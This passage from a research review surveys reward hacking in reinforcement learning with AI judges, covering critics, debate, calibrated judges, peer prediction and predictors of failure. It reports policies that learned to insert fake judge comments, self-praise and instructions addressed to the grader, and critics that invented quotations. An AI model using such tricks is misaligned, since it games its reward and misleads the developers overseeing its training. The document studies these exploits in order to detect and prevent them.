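With no critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its answers. About 90% of answers contained them by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%.

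Staying near the peak matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But some of this stability may have come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Another test suggests that the arguments also helped. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The judge's verdicts were then more accurate when the solver could reply to the critique than with a critique alone, and nearly as accurate as in the run with the stronger judge.

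The critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for votes against them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps but also objected to trivial ambiguities, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations. With no word limit, it wrote such long critiques that it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain.

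Kenton and colleagues therefore expect critics to exploit judges by default unless the developer restricts them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic won with spurious objections. In their own preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the policy was no better than no critic. Results were worse when the judge compared two solutions than when it graded one at a time, which may also be a problem for developers who reward policies through tournaments.

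### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with AI models and 507 people who were not experts in the topics they judged. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose the more believable of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

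With debate, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final gap of about 9 points is a better measure of debate's benefit than the 16-point rise, because people in the debate condition started below chance and guessing at random would have brought them back to 50%. They started that low partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with a false belief about the topic.

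An accuracy of 57.6% on two-way choices corresponds to a J of only about 0.15. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, or a J of about 0.31. A J of that size would give a policy a usable signal if the errors were random, but the study did not train a policy on the verdicts.

AI judges had mixed results in the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left less room for a debate to improve their answers and more room for it to make them worse.

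### Judges with calibrated scores

A critic gives the judge more to consider, whereas calibration changes how strongly its verdict counts. Agnihotri and Kapoor built a judge with about 26 billion parameters that writes no text. It reads the problem and the solution and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect." Its score comes from three steps:

1. The judge answers the question with the options in both orders, and the average of its two probabilities for "correct" is p. This reduces any preference for whichever option comes first.
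2. A formula converts p into r = σ(a × logit(p) + b), where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p) and σ reverses that transformation.
3. The policy receives r as its reward.

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then kept both values fixed. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems, changing only the reward.

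| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge of the same size, calibrated the same way | 75.5% |
| New judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Of the training runs reviewed so far, this is the most successful one to use a reference-free judge on ordinary mathematics. The random reward barely helped, so the gain did not come from the tendency of some Qwen models to improve with any reward. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and there was no sign of reward hacking.

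Calibration may have contributed little to the result. The ordinary judge had the same underlying model and the same correction but was less well calibrated on the policy's answers. The two trained policies differed by only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The formula also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, as Landesberg's corrections do. The judges' size seems at least as important, since both had over 15 times as many parameters as the policy. Wang's largest judge had 16 times as many parameters as its policy, but the judges in that experiment were much weaker models overall.

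The new judge did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. In this test, they also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. Accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when they trained with the answer key, though the difference was not statistically significant. The judge gave correct answers an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0.

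The scores also became less trustworthy outside mathematics. Of the programs the judge scored above 0.9 before correction, only 74% worked. Refitting the formula on 100 labeled programs reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 14 points to 9. All training results come from one run per reward, with one small policy.

### Using a little ground truth

Many developers can check a few answers properly, even if they cannot check them all. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty arithmetic checker with an exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker every 10 steps, a run that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required an exact check every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept using the word that fooled the faulty checker.

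One likely reason is that a collapsed policy gives so few correct answers that an occasional exact check can reinforce very little, and the faulty checker then rewards the trigger for several more steps before the next exact check.

The choice of which answers to check also matters. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers rewarded a policy's most common answer but used true labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Even an unreliable outside check can help if it only adjusts the vote. Weighting votes by the verdicts of a checker whose acceptances were right only 25% to 39% of the time gave better results than plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verdicts to discard answers made the results worse.

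Developers can also use labels to repair the judge. In one study, researchers found short phrases that fooled a judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Average false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the eight runs that had previously collapsed no longer did. But when the researchers searched again, they found new phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Another use of labels is to estimate a new model's accuracy while a judge does most of the grading. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of 10,000 answers, and experts also mark 200 of them. If the judge's acceptance rate on those 200 is 5 points above the experts', the corrected estimate is 80%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that such a correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by at most a factor of

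1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For a judge no more accurate than the evaluated model, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most two, which is the halving described earlier.

The saving is usually smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, but their squared correlation with expert labels (ρ²) is only about 0.18, so a job that would need 1,000 expert labels still needs about 820. In experiments on multiple-choice questions, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise the limit to four, so the result is less discouraging for tasks where checking is easier than solving.

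These limits apply to precise measurements, but a developer who only wants to know whether a judge is failing needs far fewer labels. With 100 answers that experts have marked wrong, the standard error of an FPR near 0.5 is about 0.05, which is small enough to notice a rise from 0.22 to 0.54, as happened with one of Wang's better judges.

### Paying graders by comparing their reports

Peer prediction is meant to reward careful grading without labels. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed paying each grader according to how well their report predicts another grader's. For an AI judge, the payment would be a training reward.

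Suppose half of all answers are correct. A careful grader gets a favorable impression of 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If her impression of an answer is favorable, there is a 66% chance that a second careful grader's will be too. If it is unfavorable, the chance is 41%. The system turns her verdict into the matching forecast and pays her

1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the second grader accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. With a favorable impression, she can expect 0.78 for accepting the answer and 0.71 for rejecting it. With an unfavorable one, she can expect 0.76 for rejecting it and 0.69 for accepting it. Honesty therefore pays, provided that the second grader is honest too.

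Now suppose half the answers have a neat layout, which is unrelated to whether they are correct, and both graders accept those answers and reject the rest. Their verdicts always match, so their average payment rises from 0.77 to 0.86, and they no longer have to read the answers. If only one grader went back to grading carefully, her payment would drop to 0.73. A policy trained on these verdicts would learn to lay out its answers neatly, whether or not they were correct.

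In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, Prelec (2004) asks people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose 30% of graders call a proof invalid, but graders on average predicted that only 15% would. "Invalid" then earns log(0.30 / 0.15), or +0.69, while "valid" earns log(0.70 / 0.85), or −0.19. This can favor a minority who found an error and expected most others to miss it, but it cannot help if everyone misses the error.

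Both methods address graders who do not bother to check or who misreport what they found, but not graders who cannot check. AI judges may also rely on the same superficial cue without coordinating, because they learned from similar data.

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that peer prediction cannot rule out this kind of coordination when graders can all see a cue that takes little effort to observe. They also studied a scheme in which a trusted grader checks a random sample of the work. It pays graders for matching the trusted grade on that sample and pays a flat fee for unchecked work. This scheme required fewer trusted checks than many peer-prediction schemes did.

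## Predicting failure before training

Most safeguards require labels, computing power or both, so a developer would like to know in advance which training runs need them. Measurements of the starting policy and its judge can identify some risky combinations, but they are much less useful for predicting how a particular run will go.

### A risk score from two numbers

Zhou proposes a score that a developer can calculate before training:

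risk = starting FPR × (1 − starting accuracy)

This is the share of all the policy's answers that are wrong but accepted. It is also the first part of Zhou's formula for the judge-truth gap.

Before any training, Qwen3-4B answered 79.1% of arithmetic problems wrong in the short format and, as the judge, accepted 65.1% of those wrong answers. The score is 0.651 × 0.791, or 0.51, so about half of all its answers were wrong answers that it accepted. After self-play, the gap was 73.5 points.

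With full reasoning, only 16.4% of the answers were wrong, so the score could be at most 0.164 even if the judge accepted everything. The gap after training was 8.6 points. Llama-3.1-8B's score was low because, as a judge of its own answers, it accepted only 13% of the wrong ones, which limits the score to 0.13. Zhou reports that self-play inflated its verdicts less.

These cases fit the score, but the comparison with full reasoning is a weak test of it. Neither the score nor the gap can exceed the policy's error rate, so both will be low for a policy that stays accurate. A better test compares policies with more similar error rates, as in Zhou's short-format experiments with four sizes of Qwen3. Those experiments used a subset of 128 problems, so the 4B model's score differs from the one above.

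| Model | Wrong answers | Starting FPR | Risk score | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 82% | 67% | 0.55 | 64 points |
| 4B | 70% | 65% | 0.45 | 61 points |
| 8B | 68% | 44% | 0.30 | 62 points |
| 14B | 58% | 61% | 0.35 | 53 points |

The 8B model had the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. It was the strictest judge at the start but did not stay that strict. Ranking the models by error rate alone comes closer to the correct order than ranking them by risk score.

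Even a perfect order would be weak evidence with so few settings, because a useless score would put three settings in the right order by chance one time in six, and four settings one time in 24. A developer also can't tell from the order which scores are safe.

The score also cannot explain why runs with the same starting point end differently. Zhou's five Gemma runs all started with a score of about 0.41, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in only three of them. A measurement taken before training can therefore give, at best, the probability of failure.

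Wang provides a more independent test with eight policy-judge pairs. The risk score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how far the judge's verdicts deteriorated and 0.74 with how soon they did. These results are encouraging, but the eight pairs involved only four judges and two policies.

The risk score does not capture every difference between judges that affects the outcome. In Wang's other results, three judges that began with nearly equal FPRs on the smaller policy's answers, and so nearly equal risk scores, ended up as much as 13 points apart.

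### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) similarly models how likely oversight is to succeed, given how capable the overseer is and how capable the system under oversight is. Benchmark tests give this view some support, since judges miss more errors by stronger writers. If how fast hacking develops depends on the skill gap between judge and policy, a developer who improves the policy must improve the judge too. A weak judge is unsafe even with a weak policy if the speed depends instead on the judge's own ability.

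Kenton and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these two accounts. Their policy learned to exploit the weakened judge sooner, but weakening the judge had reduced both its absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy's.

Wang looked for cases where the two accounts make different predictions. The measure of a judge's ability was its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The skill gap was

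logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). Wang also measured the depth of hacking, which is the share of originally rejected wrong answers that the judge would accept later in training:

depth = (later FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

Before running the main experiments, Wang chose two comparisons, each between a small policy with a weak judge and a larger policy with a stronger judge. In both, the small policy and weak judge have the larger skill gap.

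| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Skill gap | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Depth in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger gap failed sooner and more severely, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger gap protected the judge.

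Both the policy and the judge differ within each comparison, so the smaller policy might be the cause. Wang's results for four judges that graded both policies help to check this. Three of them reached a depth of 0.5 sooner against the smaller policy and only Qwen2.5 7B took longer, whereas the skill-gap account predicts that a judge will last longer against the smaller policy, because the judge's lead over it is larger. On 324 problems that both policies always got wrong before training, the Qwen judges reached similar depths to those on all problems, so differences in the questions that each policy failed don't seem to explain the results either.

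Judges with a higher AUC tended to be hacked less deeply. Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the skill gap was only −0.30, and its confidence interval included zero.

This favors the judge's own ability as the predictor, but not conclusively. The interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs share judges and policies. Neither correlation with the speed of hacking was clearly different from zero. Wang also did not test a policy far more capable than its judge, which is the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues.

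### A prediction made in advance

Wang also tested whether a better predictor could forecast the results for new judges. Wang compared 11 measures on the first eight pairs and selected the slope that relates a judge's raw score to the chance that the answer is correct. Its rank correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

Wang recorded the predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges. Llama-3.1 8B reached a depth of 0.67, OLMo-2 7B reached 0.85 and OLMo-2 1B reached 0.99. AUC predicted the order correctly, while the slope reversed one pair. The slope's predictions were off by 0.19 on average and AUC's by about 0.10.

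The test was inconclusive, because a random measure has a one-in-six chance of ordering three judges correctly. It is still a reason to be cautious about the correlation of 0.95, because when a researcher picks the best of many measures on eight cases, part of that measure's success is probably luck.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

The risk score adds all accepted errors together, but a policy learns particular habits. In the earlier example with three types of answer, a rare type of error decided the outcome. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured each flaw separately. A flaw's exposure is

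answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

This exposure is the number of rewards the flaw would cause per step at the start of training. If a developer could sort every wrong answer into a type, the exposures would add up to Zhou's risk score times the number of answers per step.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics problems and looked for 14 known flaws. All were crude, such as meaningless symbols, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and instructions addressed to the grader. Although the seven judges had reference answers, most accepted some of these flaws.

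On its own, the policy produced a flaw in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted the flaws by replacing some examples in a short round of fine-tuning. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares between runs. This tests cause and effect better than comparing different judges would, because the same judge graded the same flaws at different frequencies.

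The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of these 12 runs, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the runs and was the most frequent in 2.

The judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, which was 97.9% accurate, in all three runs. It exploited the original, which was 93.3% accurate, in one run.

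In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two flaws and recorded their predictions before training. In one run, the first flaw appeared in 2.13% of answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The second appeared in 0.59%, with an acceptance rate of 90%. With 256 answers per step, their exposures were

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4

As predicted, the policy exploited the first flaw first. It did so at step 60, within the predicted range of steps 44 to 153. All six predictions of the flaw and the range of steps were right.

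Exposure predicts timing because a flaw seems to need a roughly fixed number of rewards to spread. In the main runs, this number was between 234 and 804, and the number of steps before the first exploitation was about 280 divided by the exposure. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 spread in those runs.

A flaw with low exposure at the start can still be exploited later in the run. In three of the six two-flaw runs, the second flaw eventually replaced the first, although its starting exposure was below 1.5. The judge accepted the second flaw more often, which mattered more once most answers contained the first. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the first exploited flaw, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

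Predicting persuasive errors would be harder. A program can count meaningless symbols, but a missing step or a wrong sum looks different in every solution. A developer would have to mark a sample of answers and sort the errors by hand, and could easily overlook a type of error that is still rare.

### Why hard questions are more dangerous

The policy exploited flaws only on hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did so in 12 of the 21 runs with planted flaws on these questions. It exploited none in 12 runs on easy questions, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight, even though some flaws there had exposures as high as 9.4.

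Early in training, the judges accepted the flaws 14.7% of the time on both sets, so they weren't more lenient on hard questions. The difference probably comes from how GRPO compares the answers in a group.

If a judge accepts one answer out of eight, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The accepted answer's score is then

(1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = 2.5

If the judge accepts seven of the eight, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is the same, so each accepted answer scores only

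(1 − 0.875) / 0.354 = 0.35

An accepted flaw therefore has seven times as much weight when every other answer fails as when six others succeed. In the experiment, the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard questions and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted flaw had about 2.6 times as much weight on the hard questions. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, it would still have had about twice as much weight on the hard questions.

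For a flaw to become more common during training, the judge must also accept it more often than the average answer in its group. If the judge accepts 65% of all answers to easy questions, a flaw that it accepts 60% of the time becomes less common. On hard questions, the same acceptance rate would be well above average.

The two sets of questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the result. But the arithmetic applies to any grader. This creates a conflict for developers, because the hard questions from which a policy has most to learn are also those where a single mistaken acceptance affects its training most.

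### Flaws that accompany good answers

Another clue about timing comes from the experiment with eight judge biases, six of which policies exploited after 68 to 478 steps. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or a certain format. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could track the score without the bonus.

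They then examined the first 60 steps of each run, before any hacking had begun, and calculated an odds ratio:

odds that a good answer has the feature / odds that a poor answer has it

A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Policies took more than 450 steps to exploit the two biases with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and 301 steps to exploit one with a ratio of 0.86. The three biases with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 took 68 to 116 steps.

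A likely reason is that training reinforces everything a good answer contains, including features that did not make it good. This makes it harder for a feature that appears mostly in poor answers to spread. Six runs are too few to establish this, and calculating the ratio requires a trustworthy measure of quality. The ratio is also measured at the start of training rather than before it.

Once the policy begins to exploit a feature, how fast the feature spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly after the policy began to exploit it, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast it spread.

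### The effect of the training recipe

The same policy and grader can also fail at different times under different training settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which small models learned to program. The runs used no AI judge, but the models could get the reward by writing their own weak tests or by memorizing the visible examples. The paper records the first step at which at least half of a model's answers did this.

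A higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean that hacking took over sooner. Exposure may have been more successful because Lyu and colleagues mostly compared flaws within a run, or between runs with the same settings, while Deng and colleagues also changed the learning rate, the order of the questions and the number of answers per question. Sampling more answers could lead to earlier hacking, probably because the model was more likely to find a rare exploit. Starting with easy questions also tended to lead to earlier hacking, perhaps because correct answers then became rare later in the run.

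They built a simulator to predict the effect of such changes. It tracks how likely the model is to solve each question, hack it or simply fail. At each step, the simulator draws answers and updates these probabilities, using rules fitted to 10 runs of a small model. It predicted when hacking would take over in a larger model under eight new recipes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the results, compared with 0.67 for predictions based on five real runs of each recipe.

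Simulation is a promising way to compare recipes before an expensive run. But the simulator used the same set of questions throughout, and programs identified the hacks. To simulate persuasive errors, a developer would need a reliable way to recognize them.

### What a developer could measure

Before training, four measurements have some support:

- The judge's FPR and AUC on the policy's own answers, which experts would have to mark. AUC was the better guide to the depth of hacking in Wang's experiment. Answers from a weaker model would make the judge look too good.
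- The number of wrong answers the judge would accept per training step, counted separately for hard questions. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that an average over all questions could hide the danger.
- The judge's acceptance rate for each common type of error, compared with its rate for correct answers. A type that it accepts more often could win in the long run even if it is rare at first.
- The results of several short runs with different random seeds. Zhou's Gemma runs show why one successful run is not enough, and Deng and colleagues' simulator shows that runs of a small model can help to rank recipes for a larger one.

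During training, the most direct check is to keep marking new answers and recalculating the FPR. Kenton and colleagues used a similar measure, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In their run without a critic, this correlation fell steadily while the reward rose. The FPR can also give an earlier warning than accuracy. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs with judges, the judge reached a depth of 0.3 before the policy's accuracy on training problems peaked.

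Comparing early outputs with late ones may reveal cruder exploits without labels. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the outputs and scores from their six hacked runs but did not tell it about the biases. The agent detected the hacking in every run, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. But the agent was looking for repeated features such as self-praise, and an ordinary arithmetic error would not produce such a pattern.

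The length of the judge's explanations is a less reliable sign. The explanations became much shorter as Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to exploit the judge, but with the weakened judge they also became shorter in the runs where debate kept the verdicts more accurate.
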